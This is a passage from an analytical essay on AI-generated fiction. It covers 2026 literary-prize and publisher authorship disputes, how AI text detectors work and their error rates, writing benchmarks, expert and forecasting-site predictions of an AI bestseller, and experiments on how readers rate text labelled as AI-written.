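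*MultiGhostBench* (2026), a later multilingual collection, used the same method with two annotators per book and describes its evaluation as limited. Reading five passages can reveal clumsy prose or a change of voice, but it is a poor way to judge whether a mystery's solution was fair or whether a reader would have given up early in the book.

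## Prizes, publishers and the problem of proving who wrote a text

Booksellers, prize juries and ordinary buyers read whole novels, so a machine-written book that won them over would be better evidence about long fiction than any test on excerpts. In 2026 several prizes and publishers were accused of accepting such work. Unlike an experimenter, however, a jury doesn't know which texts came from a model. Before one of these cases can count as evidence about the quality of AI writing, somebody has to establish that AI did the writing, and how much of it.

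### A bestseller under suspicion

The most prominent case is that of Thélyson Orélien, a 38-year-old Haitian-born writer who has lived in Canada since 2010. His first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), follows a migrant from Haiti to Quebec and came out in France on 19 August 2026. The Paris publisher Grasset reportedly paid €300,000 for the French rights, and the book sold in more than twenty countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. Le Nouvelliste's *« C'était ça ou mourir » de Thélyson Orélien en tête des livres* (2026) reports that it topped a French bestseller list for the week of 4 to 10 September. The jury of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, included it in its first selection.

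On 21 September the novel won the fiction prize of Fnac, a French retail chain that sells books. The chain's magazine marked the win with an interview, *Thélyson Orélien, gagnant du Prix Roman Fnac* (Muratore, 2026). Hours later an anonymous X account called Balance ton Claude (roughly "Turn in your Claude") accused Orélien of having generated much of the book with AI.

The Goncourt academy dropped the novel four days later. It said several credible researchers and journalists had concluded that the book was "in all likelihood very largely" the product of AI. Orélien denied this, called the campaign against him racist and promised a file that would prove he had written the novel himself. Reporters meanwhile found that a newspaper column he published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of an article from The Philippine Star, and that a novella that won an audience prize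 in 2010 contained phrases from a French book published in 1960.

On 14 October he told the news agency AFP that no sentence in the novel came from a machine. The same day, *Utilisation de l'IA* (Fragasso-Marquis, 2026) reported that his Canadian publisher, Boréal, conceded it had no proof on the question of AI but condemned the plagiarism he had by then admitted. Three days later, *Allégations d'IA* (Glorieux, 2026) reported that he had given up trying to document the novel's origins.

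Independent specialists hired by Boréal then examined working files that Orélien had supplied. On 21 October Boréal announced that they had found tags from AI tools in the metadata of some documents, which records details such as when a file was created and with what program. *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Chauvin, 2026) reports that Boréal stopped reprinting the novel and said it would publish no further manuscripts by him. In a statement quoted in Ndongo's *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*, Boréal says that AI played a part in the writing process although the author had assured it otherwise. RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reported the next day that Orélien still maintained he had written the book.

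The tags are the strongest evidence against him, because they come from his own files and do not depend on anyone's opinion of his prose. But as Legouge (2026) pointed out in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, they don't show what the AI did. Pasting in a whole generated chapter could leave a trace, and so could having a chatbot correct the spelling of a chapter already written. Drafts would settle the matter, but Chauvin reports that Orélien could produce none from before autumn 2025, and Boréal had received the manuscript on 12 September of that year. His earlier plagiarism makes his denials less persuasive, but it is not evidence about this novel. Some use of AI looks likely, but the claim that AI wrote most of the book rests mainly on detectors and on the judgment of people who have read a lot of AI prose.

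Even the detector evidence is in dispute. AFP reported in September that different tools had given different results. On 23 October the academy's president, Philippe Claudel, explained the exclusion by saying that everything pointed the same way whichever detector one used (RTL, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs*, 2026). Later tests may have agreed more than the early ones. Agreement between detectors is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, because detectors are trained on similar material and can make the same mistakes.

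If AI did write most of the novel, its success would be the most impressive result so far for book-length machine prose. Noovo Info's *Les ventes du roman de Thélyson Orélien en hausse après la polémique* (2026) reports that readers had bought about 65,000 copies by the end of September, 18,254 of them in the week of the accusation. The other 47,000 or so went to people who had no particular reason to think about AI. Many booksellers had recommended the book, and its sales had been rising each week, which suggests that readers were not discouraging others from buying it. We cannot tell from the sales whether the credit belongs to a model, to Orélien or to the editors at his publishers, and the subject probably helped too.

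Weekly sales rose by 46% after the accusation, from 12,506 copies. The rise does not show that readers do not mind AI, because the Fnac prize and the scandal came on the same day and sales were already climbing. An anonymous publishing executive told AFP that this made the effect of the affair hard to estimate.

### From a whole novel to ten words

Publishers have had the same trouble as prize juries. The New York Times reported that in March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and withdrew the British one. Ballard had first published the book herself, and readers had already complained online that it sounded like AI. She denied having written it with AI, and said that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it. If her account is right, she did not know how much of her own book a machine had produced.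 Either way, Hachette's editors had bought a text that some readers found suspicious, which is modest evidence that AI prose can get past a large commercial publisher in a genre where pace and shock matter more than fine sentences.

Philippe Jaenada's *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*, which won the Goncourt in November, is at the other extreme. It is a very long book about the unsolved murder of a young Breton woman in the late 1940s. Jaenada says he used AI three times, according to Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026). He asked two chatbots whether a young woman's long hair or a Paris pavement would dry faster on a mild night, and got absurdly precise answers that contradicted each other. He asked whether a corpse's fingers wrinkle in hot water. He also hid ten AI-written words in the text as a joke.

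Dozens of readers sent in guesses, but none found the ten words. Jaenada revealed them on the radio on 6 November. They are half of a sentence on page 215 that plays on a French idiom by saying that believing something costs nothing (literally, "eats no bread") but doesn't put any bread on the table either. The challenge is worthless as a test of whether readers can recognise AI, because a random guess would almost never pick the right half-sentence from such a long book, and ten words are too few to have a recognisable style.

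People on social media objected that the academy had excluded one writer on suspicion of using AI and honoured another who boasted of using it. The academy could answer that using AI for ten words is different from using it for most of a novel, but that answer requires knowing how much of the text AI wrote, which nobody could establish for Orélien.

### How a detector decides

The Goncourt academy, Balance ton Claude's followers and the press have all relied on AI detectors, so it matters how the detectors work and how often they are wrong.

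Early detectors ran a text through a language model to compute its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model, and treated a low score as a sign of machine writing. Some also measured how much perplexity varied from sentence to sentence, on the theory that people mix plain sentences with odd ones. But a person who writes simply, with common words and familiar constructions, can get the same low score as a model.

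Newer detectors such as Pangram are classifiers, which learn the difference from examples. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe the training:

1. The developers collect a large number of texts by people.
2. For each one, they have a language model write a counterpart on the same subject and of similar length, so that the program can't simply learn that people and machines write about different things.
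3. They train the program to tell the two apart.
4. They run it over a large stock of other human texts and pick out the ones that it wrongly calls AI.
5. They have a model write counterparts to those texts too, add both to the training material and train the program again.

The last two steps matter most for anyone accused, because they train the program on the human writing it would otherwise flag.

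Either sort of detector produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as AI. A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. It caught only 26% of AI texts and flagged 9% of human ones. Detectors have since improved considerably. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several of them on nearly 2,000 human passages and AI versions of those passages. Only Pangram could keep its false alarms to 0.5% of human texts and still catch AI text reliably. In the fine-tuning experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of the 150 human passages.

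Pangram's record of no false alarms in 150 tries is good, but a program with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would match it fairly often, and one with a rate of 2% would occasionally. In the same experiment, Pangram caught only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models, which is the main weakness in detection.

A book also gives a detector many chances to be wrong. Suppose that a program splits a human novel into 200 segments and has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. On average it will flag one segment, and if the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A report that a detector found some AI writing in a novel is therefore very weak evidence. Flags on most of the segments are much stronger evidence, though not as strong as multiplying the probabilities would suggest, because the segments share an author whose style may cause the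 same error throughout the book.

### Second-language writers, and human detectors

Writing style did mislead early AI detectors. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of these essays as AI-written. All seven wrongly flagged about a fifth of the essays, and at least one flagged nearly every essay. They made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average fell to about 12%.

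Emi and Spero report that Pangram is not biased against non-native writers. They developed the program, but their claim is plausible because a classifier can learn from second-language prose, which a simple measure of predictability cannot do. Pangram may still be less accurate on other kinds of English. A literary short story from Harare or Port-au-Prince has little in common with a student's essay for a language test, except that both may differ from most of the program's training text.

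People who often use chatbots can detect AI writing as well as the best software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, showed readers 300 non-fiction articles, half of them by AI. When five frequent users voted on each article, the majority was wrong about one of the 300. They stayed accurate even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI articles or tried to make them sound human. People who seldom used chatbots did about as well as guessing, as in the tests with general readers.

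So a few people online may spot AI writing that a jury missed. Literary jurors are chosen for their knowledge of literature, and Sears and Weisberg found that this knowledge does not help people detect AI text. Their test used articles, though, and half of them were by AI, so the readers were in a very different situation from someone who suspects that AI wrote a novel.

### What a flag is worth

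How far a detector's flag can be trusted depends on how common AI texts are among those it checks. For example, a contest might run 10,000 entries through a good detector that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones.

If 5% of the entries are AI, there are 500 of them, and the detector flags 475. It also flags 0.5% of the 9,500 human entries, which is about 48. Of the 523 flagged entries, 475 are really AI, or about 91%. If only 1% of the entries are AI, the detector flags 95 of those and about 50 human ones, so only about 66% of its flags are right. One accused author in three is innocent, though the detector has not become any worse. In general, where b is the share of entries that are AI, c the share of AI texts the detector catches and f the share of human texts it wrongly flags:

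chance that a flagged text is AI = (c × b) ÷ (c × b + f × (1 − b))

The table below keeps c at 95% and varies the other two. The last row uses the average error rate from the TOEFL essays.

| Human texts wrongly flagged | 1% of entries are AI | 5% are AI | 23% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 66% | 91% | 98% |
| 2% | 32% | 71% | 93% |
| 61% | 2% | 8% | 32% |

A flag from the good detector multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 0.95 ÷ 0.005, which is 190. That is strong evidence, and it is a mistake to dismiss a flag from a modern detector as noise. But the odds may be small to begin with, and other evidence can lower them again.

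### The Caine Prize review

In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing for the short story "The Blue Fighter". Within days, Vauhini Vara, the novelist who had competed with a model trained on her own books, reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had classified the whole story as AI-generated except for an excerpt from someone else's poem.

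Kundizeza denied using AI. In ABC News' *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), he describes the story as deeply personal, with characters and a setting drawn from his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. He responded to the suggestion that it didn't resemble his earlier work by saying that writers change style and can improve a great deal in five years or more. He also argued that detection technology is biased against African writers. Radical Books Collective, which organises book clubs and literary events, described him as one of a series of Black authors facing such accusations, alongside Orélien, Jamir Nazir and Jerry Falade.

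The trustees opened a review on 11 October and published the outcome a month later on the Caine Prize's *Press* page. They interviewed the author, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts that predated the final submission and represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The author and the magazine supplied documents that showed the story developing between April and June 2025, and Kundizeza had been in considerable contact with the poet whose work inspired it. The trustees found no evidence that AI had produced the story, and the award stands. They also said that detection tools alone are not a reliable basis for deciding who wrote a text.

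The review found no evidence of AI, but that doesn't prove none was used. A person could generate a story elsewhere and retype it into Word, and 27 hours is an upper figure. The organisation running the review had awarded the prize, so it had an obvious interest in finding that a person wrote the story. But the record went back more than a year before anyone made an accusation, and parts of it involved other people, who would have had to go along with a deception.

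Suppose that one prize story in twenty is written by AI, so the odds that a given story is AI-written are 1 to 19 before any test. A flag from the good detector raises them to 10 to 1. Now suppose that a record like Kundizeza's, with several drafts, contact with the poet and months of development, is ten times as likely from an author who wrote the story as from one who did not. The odds fall back to even. If the record is fifty times as likely, they become 5 to 1 in the author's favour. There is no measured figure for how strong such evidence is, and the detector's error rate on this kind of prose is also uncertain. The trustees' decision is reasonable, since the forensic evidence concerned this particular story and the detector could only compare it with others, but it is also reasonable to remain somewhat unsure.

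Kundizeza's charge of bias has two parts. The first is about the software, and the evidence for it is strong for the early detectors and thin for the current ones. The second is about who gets tested. Even a detector with the same error rate for every group of writers would produce more false accusations against a group whose prizewinners were checked more often, and people who run a winning story through Pangram out of suspicion don't choose it at random.

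Unless new evidence turns up, the case does not help answer whether AI can match skilled writers. One high score from a program does not justify listing it as a machine victory.

### What drafts can prove

Boréal and the Caine Prize trustees each stopped arguing about the prose and hired somebody to examine the files. This evidence, called provenance, includes drafts, metadata, correspondence and the version history that some word processors keep. The inquiries reached opposite results, which is encouraging, because a procedure that always gave the same result would be useless.

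Relying on provenance is also unfair because it favours authors who keep good records, regardless of what they wrote. A novelist who overwrites the same file every morning has no drafts to show, and neither does one whose laptop died. Missing drafts should therefore count only a little against an author. Orélien's position was worse because he had promised a file of proof and then given up on it, and the files he did hand over contained the tags.

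Good records of the writing process will probably become easier to fake. Models can already write a rough draft with crossed-out ideas on request, and agents that operate a computer could type a story into Word over several weeks. Twenty-seven hours of editing time would then prove very little. Evidence that involves other people, such as an editor who remembers arguing about the ending, should stay reliable longer.

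For 2027, the Caine Prize will require publishers to state whether AI played a part in each story they submit. Shortlisted writers must also make their own declaration, and the judges will receive guidance on how to raise concerns. Declarations can't detect AI use, and a dishonest entrant can sign a false one. But they let the organisers act on a clear broken promise, whereas Boréal had to rely on a breach of trust.

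### Contests that admit AI, and the cases nobody hears about

Some contests, including the new Prix Pascal and Japan's Hoshi award, avoid the problem by allowing AI. In 2026, 491 of the Hoshi award's entries, or 23%, were made partly with AI. That is far above the 1% or 5% in the base-rate example, though a contest that welcomes AI naturally attracts more AI-assisted entries than one that forbids it.

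These contests could supply evidence that the scandals cannot, because accusations arise only when somebody becomes suspicious, and suspicion falls on prose that sounds like a chatbot. A writer who fine-tuned a model or heavily edited its drafts would probably escape both detection software and experienced readers. The cases that come to light are therefore likely to be the clumsier ones, and the best AI-assisted fiction of 2026 may be on a shortlist, unnoticed. Some of the accused will also be innocent, as Kundizeza's case may illustrate.

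Publishers also don't know how many of the manuscripts they reject were written by AI, so nobody can calculate a success rate. One accepted AI novel would be a much more impressive result if authors had submitted three than if they had submitted ten thousand.

A contest with declared AI entries can help show whether AI affects the quality of stories. If it had no effect, about 23% of the stories on Hoshi's shortlist should be partly AI-made, like 23% of the entries. One year would settle little, because on a shortlist of twenty the expected number is between four and five, and anything from one to eight would be compatible with chance. Ten years of results would be informative, provided that the judges read blind and the entrants told the truth. Even then, a gap might reflect differences between the writers, since beginners may be keener than established writers to use AI. The organisers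 would also have to ask how much of each story was AI-made, since "partly" covers everything from a borrowed title to a story that a model wrote from a single request.

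## The trend across models and forecasts to 2036

No contest that admits AI has ten years of shortlists yet, so any trend has to come from tests that researchers have repeated on successive models. A good test would keep its method fixed, use human judges, include human writing and cover several generations of models. No published test seems to do all four.

Hemingway-bench is a leaderboard from Surge AI, which runs a platform of paid experts. Professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors made more than 5,000 blind comparisons between pairs of AI responses. The requests included bedtime stories, emails to landlords and poems in the style of the 1950s Beat poets. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places.

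Two better-known leaderboards keep adding models but rely on weaker judges. On LMArena, members of the public choose between two answers, and according to Surge AI they often read for only a few seconds first. On EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a grader based on Claude 3.7 scores the stories.

| Test | Judges | Human writing included? | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-question checklist | Writing experts | Yes | Chatbots of 2023 |
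| Style-imitation experiment | Trained and general readers | Yes | Three models of 2024 |
| Hemingway-bench | Professional writers | No | One round, up to about the start of 2026 |
| LMArena | The public | No | New models as they come out |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | A language model | No | New models as they come out |

### Why the leaderboards give no slope

LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, a page that tracks EQ-Bench results, puts Grok-4.1 Thinking first of thirteen models with 1,721.9 points. This is an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win this share of comparisons:

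win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The runner-up, Grok-4.1, has 1,708.6 points, so the leader should beat it about 52% of the time. A model that beats its predecessor 60% of the time is about 70 points ahead. Five such steps add up to 350 points, and the newest model should then beat the oldest about 88% of the time. But if the ratings include no human writers, the oldest model could already be better than them, or the newest could still be worse.

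The LLM Stats ranking also mixes two scales in one column, which is a more basic fault. It lists the third-placed model at 87.5%, apparently a rubric score, alongside Elo ratings, so the column can't be used to plot a trend.

The grader may also reward the wrong things. Surge AI found that the grader agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, which is less than chance. Given two stories about leaving high school in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown, the grader strongly preferred the one with four metaphors in its first five sentences, while several human judges unanimously chose the other. Surge AI has a commercial interest in human judgment, and "as little as" presumably means its worst result. Fein et al. (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched human preferences 73% of the time on stories from Reddit. Different instructions and texts could explain the gap, as could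 a judge whose taste is closer to that of Reddit's readers than to that of professional writers.

Studies in which human judges compare AI writing with human writing leave little doubt that AI writing is improving, but they do not show how fast. The chatbots of 2023 passed one to four of the checklist's 14 questions, and a year later trained readers chose Claude's passages over those of MFA writers 43% of the time. These were different tasks, so the two results cannot be used to calculate a rate of progress.

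### What AI researchers have forecast

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and gave it an even chance of writing a bestselling book by 2049. Each researcher answered for only a few milestones, so this date may rest on a few dozen opinions. Researchers in later surveys gave much earlier dates.

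| Survey | Even chance of an AI bestseller by | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2049 | 352 researchers replied |
| 2019 | 2034 | Different question wording |
| 2022 | 2032, or later than about 2036 | 738 replied; the date depends on the calculation |
| 2023 | About 2030 | 2,778 replied |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. They give the 2016 forecast as 2059, which may be a slip for 2049. AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang's team reworded many questions and that much of their data is therefore not directly comparable.

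The two dates for 2022 come from different ways of combining the answers. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, uses the median forecast, which was 2046 in the 2016 survey and 2032 in the 2022 survey. Grace's team fits a probability curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. AI Impacts, which ran the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that the bestseller forecast "dropped by more than half to ~2030". If this refers to the number of years left, which was about seven in 2023, then the 2022 forecast was more than fourteen years away, or later than about 2036.

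Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half the researchers gave the year by which they saw an even chance of AI reaching a milestone, and the other half gave the chance by a fixed year. For AI that outperforms people at every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34. Among researchers who named a year, the forecast date for an AI-written bestseller moved about six years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. This was the largest shift for any of the 32 tasks that appeared in both, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

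The 2023 survey appears to be the latest with a published bestseller figure. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon, in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

### A bestseller is mostly a test of sales

In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the text could be a novel or a short story, and it had to be "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible. Grace and colleagues counted it as feasible once a top laboratory with ample resources could do it within a year of deciding to try. By this definition, AI may already have reached the milestone without anyone noticing, because no laboratory needs to have tried.

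The list ranks books by sales, so a book that is "good enough" to make it need not be well written. An AI book could make the list because its publisher advertised the machine author and people were curious, or miss it because booksellers refused to stock it. Neither outcome would be good evidence about the quality of the prose.

For a book to count as an AI bestseller, someone must also establish that AI wrote it. Thélyson Orélien's novel topped a French bestseller list, and how much of it AI wrote is still disputed. A similar case in New York would leave forecasters arguing about whether their question had been answered.

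### Forecasts that have come due

The 2016 researchers gave AI an even chance of being able, by 2026, to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Alexander dates this achievement to 2023, three years earlier than forecast. On the median measure, the forecast was 2023, which matches Alexander's date.

In 2022 the researchers predicted that AI would reach the essay milestone in 2025, and ChatGPT arrived about three months after they replied. Alexander counts nine milestones that came sooner than the group expected and none that came later, but he counted within about a year of the survey, when only early arrivals were possible. Still, the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect about three such surprises among 32 milestones. The researchers also predicted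 that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, though a program had reached that level in 2019. Because they misjudged what AI could already do, their forecasts for 2036 are not very reliable.

Their worst miss may be in mathematics. In 2023 they thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. The proof may not strictly meet the milestone, which required AI to work without further human input, but 27 years now looks far too long.

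### Forecasting sites

Since November 2020, people on Metaculus, a site that scores its forecasters, have estimated the chance of an AI-written bestseller before 2030. Their combined estimate for *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times* (2020) fell from 65% in December 2024, when Metaculus showed 266 forecasters, to 52% in October 2025.

Most of this fall can be explained by time passing, without any loss of confidence in AI. If an event has a 65% chance of happening within five years, spread evenly over time, then ten months without it reduce the chance to about 58%. The rest of the fall may have removed an inconsistency between two forecasts. In October 2025, the median date on a companion question, Metaculus' *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022), was 25 October 2029, which fits a 52% chance before 2030. In December 2024 the median was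 almost the same, 20 October 2029, but the estimate for the other question was 65%.

In October 2025, the forecasters gave a wide range, with a one-in-four chance by March 2027 and a three-in-four chance by March 2035. In July, Metaculus had shown a one-in-four chance by a slightly earlier date, 27 November 2026. That date has passed and no acknowledged case seems to have occurred, which is consistent with a 25% chance.

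Both titles refer to a book, not a novel, and the Times page lists the top five sellers in eleven categories, so an AI-written advice book would apparently count. Forecasters are much more doubtful that AI will dominate fiction. They gave a 25% chance in one copy of the site's figures from late 2025, and 32% in another, that AI would be the main writer of at least a quarter of number-one fiction bestsellers by 2050.

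Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, had these estimates in April 2026, according to Manifold's *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book*:

- 95% that a novel from one of the five biggest publishers would turn out to be by an AI by 2028
- 75% that an AI would be able to write a passable novel before 2028
- 39% that at least five purely AI-written books would make the Times fiction list before 2031
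- 32% that AI would write a whole bestselling work of fiction by April 2028

The first two estimates are far above the last two, so traders evidently think an AI novel is much easier to write and publish than to sell in large numbers. An earlier Manifold market, *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI*, closed with no such book on the Times list by the end of 2025.

### The case for continued gains

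Fine-tuning is the best reason to expect more progress. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reported that retraining a 2024 model on each author's complete works was enough to reverse expert readers' preference for human writing. The bland voice of a chatbot is therefore not a fixed limit, and a company that wanted better fiction could presumably do the same with a model two years newer.

Methods for writing whole books are also very new. The ones published in 2026 used small models, and one cost under $500 per training run, so better results are probably possible.

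General capability is also rising quickly, and faster than the surveyed researchers expected. In 2022 they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 they moved that date to 2047. A more capable model should be better at keeping a plot consistent over three hundred pages.

The argument that greater general capability improves writing is stronger for a novel's structure than for its sentences. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro, came first on Hemingway-bench. The judges found one version of GPT-5.2 excellent at emails and marketing copy but weak at creative tasks. Neither result would be likely if literary skill simply followed general ability.

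### The case for a plateau at the top

Because a computer can check a mathematical proof, a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that pass, without anyone having to read the failures. Fiction has no such check, so developers have to use a judge. The best judge models that Fein et al. trained on human preferences between stories agreed with people 78% of the time.

A judge that is wrong 22% of the time can still be useful. If its mistakes are random, they cancel some of the correct verdicts, and the training signal keeps 0.78 − 0.22 = 56% of its strength, so the model still improves, but more slowly. Systematic mistakes are much worse. For example, the grader that gave a high score to four metaphors in five sentences would train a model to use even more.

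In 2023, surveyed researchers expected AI to write a bestseller about twenty years before it solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but it appears to have solved one first. This fits the idea that AI improves fastest where a machine can check the answer. Slower progress in writing does not mean that progress has stopped, however. AI could write school essays by the date the researchers forecast or sooner, even though essays have no automatic check either.

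Another argument is that rewards favour average taste. Sui found that models' sentences improved more than human ones as they became less predictable, and suggests that edited human prose is already in the best range of predictability. If so, making models less predictable should help only until they write about as unpredictably as good authors, which would bring them to the human level but not obviously past it. A program scored the quality, though, so the finding depends on how that program judges writing.

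Nik Khah tested whether post-training makes models prefer predictable writing as well as produce it. Seven versions of two small models, taken from different stages of training, wrote 1,400 very short stories. The models also judged pairs of stories. Each was given two stories and an unfinished sentence about which was more creative, and its preference was the story it was likelier to name. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges. So a model that writes blandly does not necessarily prefer bland writing, and developers may be able to use its judgment to improve its prose. The experiment did not test the human ratings used in post-training, which may be the source of the blandness.

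The claim that expert judges disagree too much to teach a model anything has less support. In the style-imitation experiment, trained readers agreed more about quality once fine-tuning had brought the AI about level with the human writers, even though one would expect subtler differences to cause more disagreement. These readers had similar training, and a panel of critics from several countries might agree less, but at least one group of experts had taste consistent enough for a model to learn.

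Slow feedback makes it hard to train models to write whole books. The Booker Prize will announce about ten winners by 2036, and a model can't learn much from so few. A developer could pay experts for more feedback. At the checklist study's rates, an expert assessment of an 80,000-word novel costs about $1,100, so having three experts assess each of 2,000 novels would cost around $6.6 million and take 180,000 hours. That is a small expense for a leading AI company, but most customers want emails and reports, so whether a plateau appears may depend on whether any company thinks literary fiction is worth the money.

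### How the forecasts differ by threshold

| Threshold | Closest forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Readers cannot tell the difference | School essay with high grades (2016 survey) | Even chance by 2026; happened by 2023 |
| General readers prefer the AI text | AI book on the Times list (Metaculus, October 2025) | Even chance by late 2029, three in four by March 2035 |
| Trained readers prefer it to skilled writers' work | None | None |
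| Whole books rank with the best human ones | "Rapid progress" scenario for 2030 (expert panel) | No usable probability |

The plateau argument hardly applies to the first two thresholds, because post-training already rewards what ordinary readers like. Bestseller status is a poor measure of that preference, but the Metaculus estimate at least concerns an observable event.

The last row comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of specialists who make regular forecasts. In its rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world is closest to this scenario, and 28% to choose the slow scenario.

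According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the original report presented the 23% as a probability, and the organisers changed the wording after critics objected. The difference matters because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. Panel members also choose the scenario that fits best overall, so they could choose the rapid one because of progress in software and medicine, even if no AI novel deserved a prize.

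A researcher can therefore expect an AI bestseller around 2030 without having any view about the Pulitzer. The chance that AI books will rank with the best by 2036 should be well below the three-in-four chance of a bestseller, because the standard is higher and there is much less feedback. How far below is a matter of judgment, and the researchers' record suggests that AI could reach that standard earlier than expected.

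## Experiments that change only the author's name

Some readers of a prize-worthy AI novel would know or suspect that a machine had written it. Blind comparisons deliberately exclude the effect of that knowledge. To measure it, researchers randomly assign readers to two groups and show both the same text, telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. Any reliable difference in ratings must therefore come from the label. Readers who believe AI was involved usually rate the text lower, an effect called the disclosure penalty.

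The method depends on misleading some readers. It also can't show how people come to believe that AI made an unlabelled work, as *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a paper on AI art, points out.

### Sixteen experiments by one team

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) has the largest body of evidence, from 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. In a typical experiment, people recruited online each read and rated a poem or short story by ChatGPT, with a note that named the author as either an AI or "a participant in a prior study". The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

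*The authenticity penalty*, a trade-magazine summary, adds that the effect was negative and statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments and averaged 0.24 standard deviations, a small gap compared with the spread of readers' ratings. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who believed the author was human would give the higher rating about 57% of the time.

The team then spent much of the project trying to remove the penalty. They tried first and third person, poems and prose, and sad and happy stories. A story about aliens had a smaller penalty than one about people, but the difference disappeared when they repeated the experiment. Articles about AI's emotional abilities raised readers' opinion of AI but did not reduce the penalty. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty at first, but made no difference in two later attempts.

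Describing the text as a collaboration didn't help either. For their last experiment, the researchers used five winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition, which people had presumably written without AI. Telling readers that an AI had written a story lowered its score by 0.393 points, and telling them that a person had written it using an AI model lowered it by 0.390. So an author who admits to some help may lose as many points as one who admits to having written nothing. The result also suggests how much a false accusation of using AI could lower a story's score, since only the label changed.

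Readers may care what kind of help AI gave. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) reports that disclosing AI assistance lowered quality ratings for essays and stories, especially when AI had generated new content. The two findings are consistent if readers who are told only that someone used an AI model assume it did most of the writing.

Raj and his co-authors think the label lowers ratings because it makes the text seem less authentic. In the eight experiments that asked about authenticity, the label lowered ratings by 0.327 points. The researchers estimated that they could predict 0.292 points of that drop, about nine-tenths, from readers finding the text less authentic. The remaining 0.034 was indistinguishable from zero.

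The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not how authentic the stories felt to readers. The same people answered both questions in one sitting, and a reader who enjoyed a story less for any reason might also call it less authentic. In some of the experiments, perceived effort, emotional depth and liking for the author explained the penalty about as well. Authenticity is the best candidate because it explained the penalty in every experiment that measured it, but it is still a guess that readers have one underlying reason.

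### Losing oneself in a story

Ratings could fall under an AI label because people think they ought to mark a machine down. In *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) instead measured transportation, the feeling of being absorbed in a story's world. They gave readers short stories by human authors and told some of them that an AI had written the stories. Among 325 German readers, average absorption on a seven-point scale was 4.91 under the human name and 4.35 under the AI label, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations.

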